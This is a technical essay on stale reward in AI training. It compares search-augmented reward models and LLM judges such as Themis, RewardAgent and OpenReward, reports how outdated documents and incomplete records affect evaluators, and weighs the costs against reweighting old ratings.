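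The weight w determines whether the check can correct stale reward. Suppose the ordinary reward model scores the old answer higher by a margin d, and the check correctly gives the new answer 1 and the old one 0. With λ at 1, the old answer's total margin is d − w. If d is log 9, or 2.20, a weight of 1 reduces the margin only to 1.20, so the old answer still wins, and the developer would need a weight above 2.20. Reward models use different scales, so a weight that is large enough for one may be too small for another. The developer should therefore set it using margins measured on matched pairs. A larger weight also increases the effect of the check's errors. If the search returns an old article and the check gives the old answer 1 and the new one 0, the old answer's margin grows to d + w.

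*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an LLM judge that reads two answers, searches as often as it needs to, and names the better one without giving a numerical score. Hu and colleagues used its verdicts to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. Once stored in this way, the verdicts can go out of date like any other label.

### What search added in tests

Li and colleagues compared Themis with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, Vicuna-7B, and trained on the same 13,604 pairs. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in these pairs. The table shows each model's accuracy on some of the test tasks after training on all the tasks together.

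| Task | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Translation | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia lookup | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
| All test pairs | 75.6% | 93.3% |

Themis's large overall gain came mostly from tasks with a specialised tool. Google search is the most useful tool for a changed fact, but on the Google task Themis did worse than the model without tools. The combined training may be the cause, because a version trained only on the Google task scored 76.1%, against 65.1% for the model without tools.

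The weather result also suggests a problem with the test. An ordinary reward model chose the right answer 84% of the time, even though it can't look up the weather. It may have been responding to something in the way GPT-4 writes wrong answers, a clue that would be missing if two answers differed only in the name of an office-holder.

RewardAgent's results are harder to apply to changed facts, because by default it takes its evidence from a language model's stored knowledge. With GPT-4o mini checking answers against its stored knowledge, RewardAgent averaged 72.5% across three benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. Switching to Google search lowered the average to 70.3% and reduced accuracy on JudgeBench, which Peng and colleagues used to test knowledge, from 68.2% to 60.7%. They suggest that irrelevant search results may have caused the drop. With the weaker Llama-3-8B as the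 checker, however, search raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 55.2%.

For a fact that changed after the checking model's cutoff, I expect search to help more than these averages suggest, because the model's stored answer is wrong. The default version could make stale reward worse, because if ArmoRM and the checking model both learned the old fact, the check would increase the old answer's lead.

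OpenReward shows the largest benefit from search, on questions similar to those it trained on. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical research. Its accuracy across those subjects averaged 91.3%, compared with 68.0% for RM-R1, a judge without search that Hu and colleagues trained further on the same 27,000 pairs. Training mattered as much as access to search, since GPT-4o reached only 62.8% with search and 54.1% without it. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5%, barely more than the 78.1% of a judge without search, though that judge had trained on far more data.

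Hu and colleagues made each training pair by having a language model answer a question with and without a source document, then labelling the answer written with the document as better. This makes labels easy to produce, but the pairs include no case where the judge should reject a document because it is old. The Wikipedia copy that OpenReward searches dates from 2018, so it would support answers that name Stoltenberg as head of NATO and Elizabeth II as queen. It would also support Donald Trump as US president, which is correct in 2026 only by coincidence.

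No one seems to have tested Themis, RewardAgent or OpenReward on facts that changed on a known date. Some existing tests could count a correction as a mistake. For example, Hu and colleagues report that OpenReward agreed with 75.2% of the labels in UltraFeedback, but some of those labels may have gone out of date since 2023.

### Evidence that used to be right

*When Benchmarks Age* found that old passages could lead models to give older answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* measures this effect on questions that a model answers correctly without any documents. It uses 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each documented by official sources. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end a 40-year-old doctrine of deference to federal agencies.

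Adding one outdated document, with no instruction to follow it, turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. Telling the models to follow the document raised the shares to 66% and 75%. An outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from the much stronger GPT-5.5. The four open models in the main comparison followed matching up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use evidence but couldn't reliably tell whether it still applied.

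The most useful experiment for designing an evaluator changed only the date of the question and kept the old document. In each of 50 cases, the researchers asked about one date when the document was still valid and another after it had been replaced. Giving the dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters improved less.

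So a search result headed "March 2022" may not be enough. A line such as "Jens Stoltenberg was secretary general until 1 October 2024" should work better, at least with a large model. The databases used to build matched pairs already contain such end dates, but a developer who has the end date could often correct the label directly. Open-ended search is most useful for changes that nobody has listed, and those are less likely to come with a clear end date.

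Filtering the search results helps somewhat. *Stale-Document Poisoning* tested a method that ranks documents by relevance, recency and signs that something has replaced them. When dates were accurate, it reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking.

*An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter filter. A language model discards any passage that doesn't fit the time the question is about, so an article written before the iPhone 17 came out can't serve as evidence about its camera. This filter should work well when the question names something new. It may miss outdated evidence for a question like "Who leads NATO?", which doesn't name anything new and which an article from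 2022 appears to answer.

### Records with missing entries

Official records of what has replaced what could supply the missing end dates, but such records are often incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests how judges handle the gaps, using 48 cases in which one internet standard replaced another. Each question asked which document specified some topic as of a given date. For each replacement, the researchers wrote or selected four answers:

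- a fault, which cites the old document after its replacement
- a control, which cites the new document on the same date
- a date control, which cites the old document at a time when it was still current
- a decoy, which cites a different document that a newer one has updated but not replaced

The fault was the only error. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, with the sentences that mentioned the replacement removed. They got credit for catching a fault only if they gave the replacement as their reason for the rejection.

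When the prompt included a line from a correct record, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 faults. A simple program that checked the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 of the old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults the judges caught and how many of the 48 decoys they wrongly called outdated.

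| Judge | Faults caught: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and warning | Decoys flagged: texts only | With incomplete record | With record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Gemini caught almost every fault when it had only the texts and almost none when it also had the incomplete record. It raised no objection of any kind to the 23 faults it missed. The pattern was the same with a different random selection of missing entries. Every judge missed faults it had caught without the record, and none caught any new ones.

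A true statement in the record could also cause this. When the line correctly read "no replacement recorded", Gemini still caught only 6 faults and GPT-5.5 only 10. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, although the improvement for Claude wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Labelling the record as an unverified note had a similar effect.

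The false alarms returned too. The record was correct about all the decoys, so a judge that compared the record with the texts case by case would have had little reason to start flagging them. The researchers conclude that the warning probably made the judges rely on the texts instead of the record.

These results let us estimate how complete a record has to be before it catches more faults than the texts alone. Suppose it includes a share k of all replacements, and the judge catches all of those plus a share g of the others. The total share caught is

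k + (1 − k)g

Gemini caught 43 of the 48 faults from the texts alone, but only 1 of the 24 whose entries were missing from the record. The record therefore helps Gemini catch more faults only if it includes more than about 89% of replacements. For Claude, which caught 37 of 48 and 9 of 24, the threshold is about 63%. The record also reduces false alarms, which this calculation ignores, so a less complete record might still be worthwhile.

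If a developer keeps a list of changed facts, and the evaluator's prompt includes "no change recorded" for every fact that isn't on it, the evaluator may no longer detect changes that other evidence would reveal. It seems safer to add a line to the prompt only when the list has an entry, and to test the evaluator with some entries removed.

In the swapped-reference experiment, some judges made nearly the opposite mistake and overrode the answer key in their prompts. But many of those keys contained absurd answers, while a statement that a document is still in force looks ordinary. A judge can apparently give supplied information too little weight in one setting and too much in another.

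In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but objected to 43 of 48 date controls, so it was rejecting old documents whatever date the question gave. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5. In the main experiment, the similarity between documents affected the judges. Given only the texts, Gemma caught 29 of 33 faults when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. News reports about an old and a new office-holder may look less alike than two versions of a standard, so an evaluator could miss those changes more often.

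### When an evaluator would search

Even a good search tool helps only if the evaluator uses it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether language models with web search look for changes that the user hasn't mentioned. The changes were deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended.

Each event had a direct and an indirect question. After the computer scientist Tony Hoare died in March 2026, the direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect one was which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person all three times with search turned off. If the model left the person out once it could search, it had probably found the change.

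The table shows the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct to indirect questions when the models used their own providers' search tools.

| Type of change | Low reasoning effort | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Departures from office | 18.7 | 15.0 |

Most of the failures on deaths happened because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. The researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model, search tool and reasoning effort, at least 75% of these failures involved no such search. At low effort, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 96.5% of direct questions correctly but only 26.5% of indirect ones, and it didn't search at all on 68% of the indirect questions. At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered 94.5% of indirect questions correctly, with a median of 16 queries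 per question.

These models were writing answers. An evaluator scoring an answer has some advantage, because the doubtful name is already in the text. If the answer says that Stoltenberg leads NATO, checking it is close to answering a direct question. But many answers, such as a draft letter addressed to Stoltenberg or a list of speakers to invite that includes Tony Hoare, depend on a fact without stating it. The evaluator would have to work out that inviting Hoare assumes he is alive.

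RewardAgent could miss such cases at two points. It chooses its checks based on the prompt alone, and a request for a polite letter may not seem to need a factual check. To save searches, it then checks only facts on which the two answers differ, so if both letters address Stoltenberg, it won't check the name. This wouldn't change which letter scores higher, but the policy would get no training signal that both are wrong.

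Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check who holds an office more readily than whether someone has died because offices change hands routinely. An evaluator that does the same would be least likely to check facts that have held for decades, such as who the British monarch is. In the swapped-reference experiment, judges had the most trouble accepting a new answer to questions with stable answers. So the facts an evaluator is least likely to check may also be the ones on which its stored knowledge is hardest to override.

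Training can change how often an evaluator searches. When Hu and colleagues rewarded OpenReward only for correct verdicts, it searched less and became less accurate. When they also rewarded it for choosing the right tool, even if the verdict was wrong, it searched too much. Their final version gives the reward for tool choice only when the verdict is correct. But if most training questions concern facts that haven't changed, looking for changes will rarely improve the verdict, and training may discourage it. Including some changed facts in the training pairs would make these searches more likely to be rewarded.

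### Adding text to an ordinary reward model

An option that takes fewer resources is to add the current fact to the prompt of an existing reward model. The closest test used facts about users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave pretrained Skywork-Reward-V2 models a query, stored notes about the user and two answers. A chatbot had used the notes to write only one of the answers, and the user had already said which answer they preferred.

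On 291 pairs where the user had a clear preference, the reward models agreed with the user 58.8% of the time on average. Always choosing the kind of answer that users preferred more often would have been about as accurate. The reward models and an LLM judge chose the answers based on the notes substantially more often than users did. Users had no general preference for those answers. When the chatbot was instructed to use the notes where appropriate, users preferred the answer with notes in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the rest.

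The low agreement wasn't only due to inconsistent users, because a small model trained on such judgements predicted their choices 72.8% of the time. One explanation is that the reward models gave credit for using the supplied text, whether or not it improved the answer. This would correct a stale score if the text were current, but produce one if the text were out of date. It might also raise the score of an answer that names Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor, when the question is about NATO in 2022.

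Because the experiment concerned personal preferences, it can't show how accurately a reward model uses evidence about public facts. The matched pairs could test that directly. A developer would score the old and new answers with a current document, an outdated document and an irrelevant document in the prompt in turn. With the current document, the new answer should score higher when the question is about the present, and the old answer should score higher when it is about the past. The irrelevant document should leave the margin between the two scores roughly unchanged.

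### Costs and failures compared with reweighting

Reweighting changes how the reward model is trained and adds nothing to the cost of each score afterwards. Search adds a cost every time the evaluator uses it. Suppose a training run scores eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts, and 1% of the prompts concern changed facts. Finding current answers for *When Benchmarks Age* cost about 6 cents per question. At that price:

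| When the evaluator searches | Number of lookups | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| For every answer | 800,000 | $48,000 |
| Once per prompt | 100,000 | $6,000 |
| Once per prompt about a changed fact | 1,000 | $60 |

The cheapest option requires the developer to know which prompts those are. The figures also leave out the time the training run spends waiting. Ma and colleagues note that evaluators that write text need a lot of computing power and can slow reinforcement learning considerably.

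Their own system searches in advance for the facts that a good answer to each question should contain. A small model with 4 billion parameters then checks answers against that list. They report that this model performs about as well as one with more than 200 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that such lists are hard to keep stable because the web changes.

The two methods also fail in different circumstances:

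| | Reweighting old ratings | Giving the evaluator evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Dates on the ratings, and new ratings that include the current answer | A current source, and an evaluator that uses it |
| When the score can become current | After enough new ratings and retraining | When the source has the new fact |
| Facts that haven't changed | Correct old ratings lose influence | Irrelevant or outdated documents can overturn correct scores |
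| Typical reason for missing a change | Raters don't know about it, or never see the new answer | The evaluator doesn't search, or treats an incomplete record as complete |
| Changes in taste | Follows them | Usually has nothing to look up |

A developer could use current evidence to judge answers to questions about the present and still discount old ratings of tone and format. With RewardAgent's formula, the developer would update the preference score and the factual check separately, then recheck whether w is large enough, because retraining the reward model can change the size of its margins.
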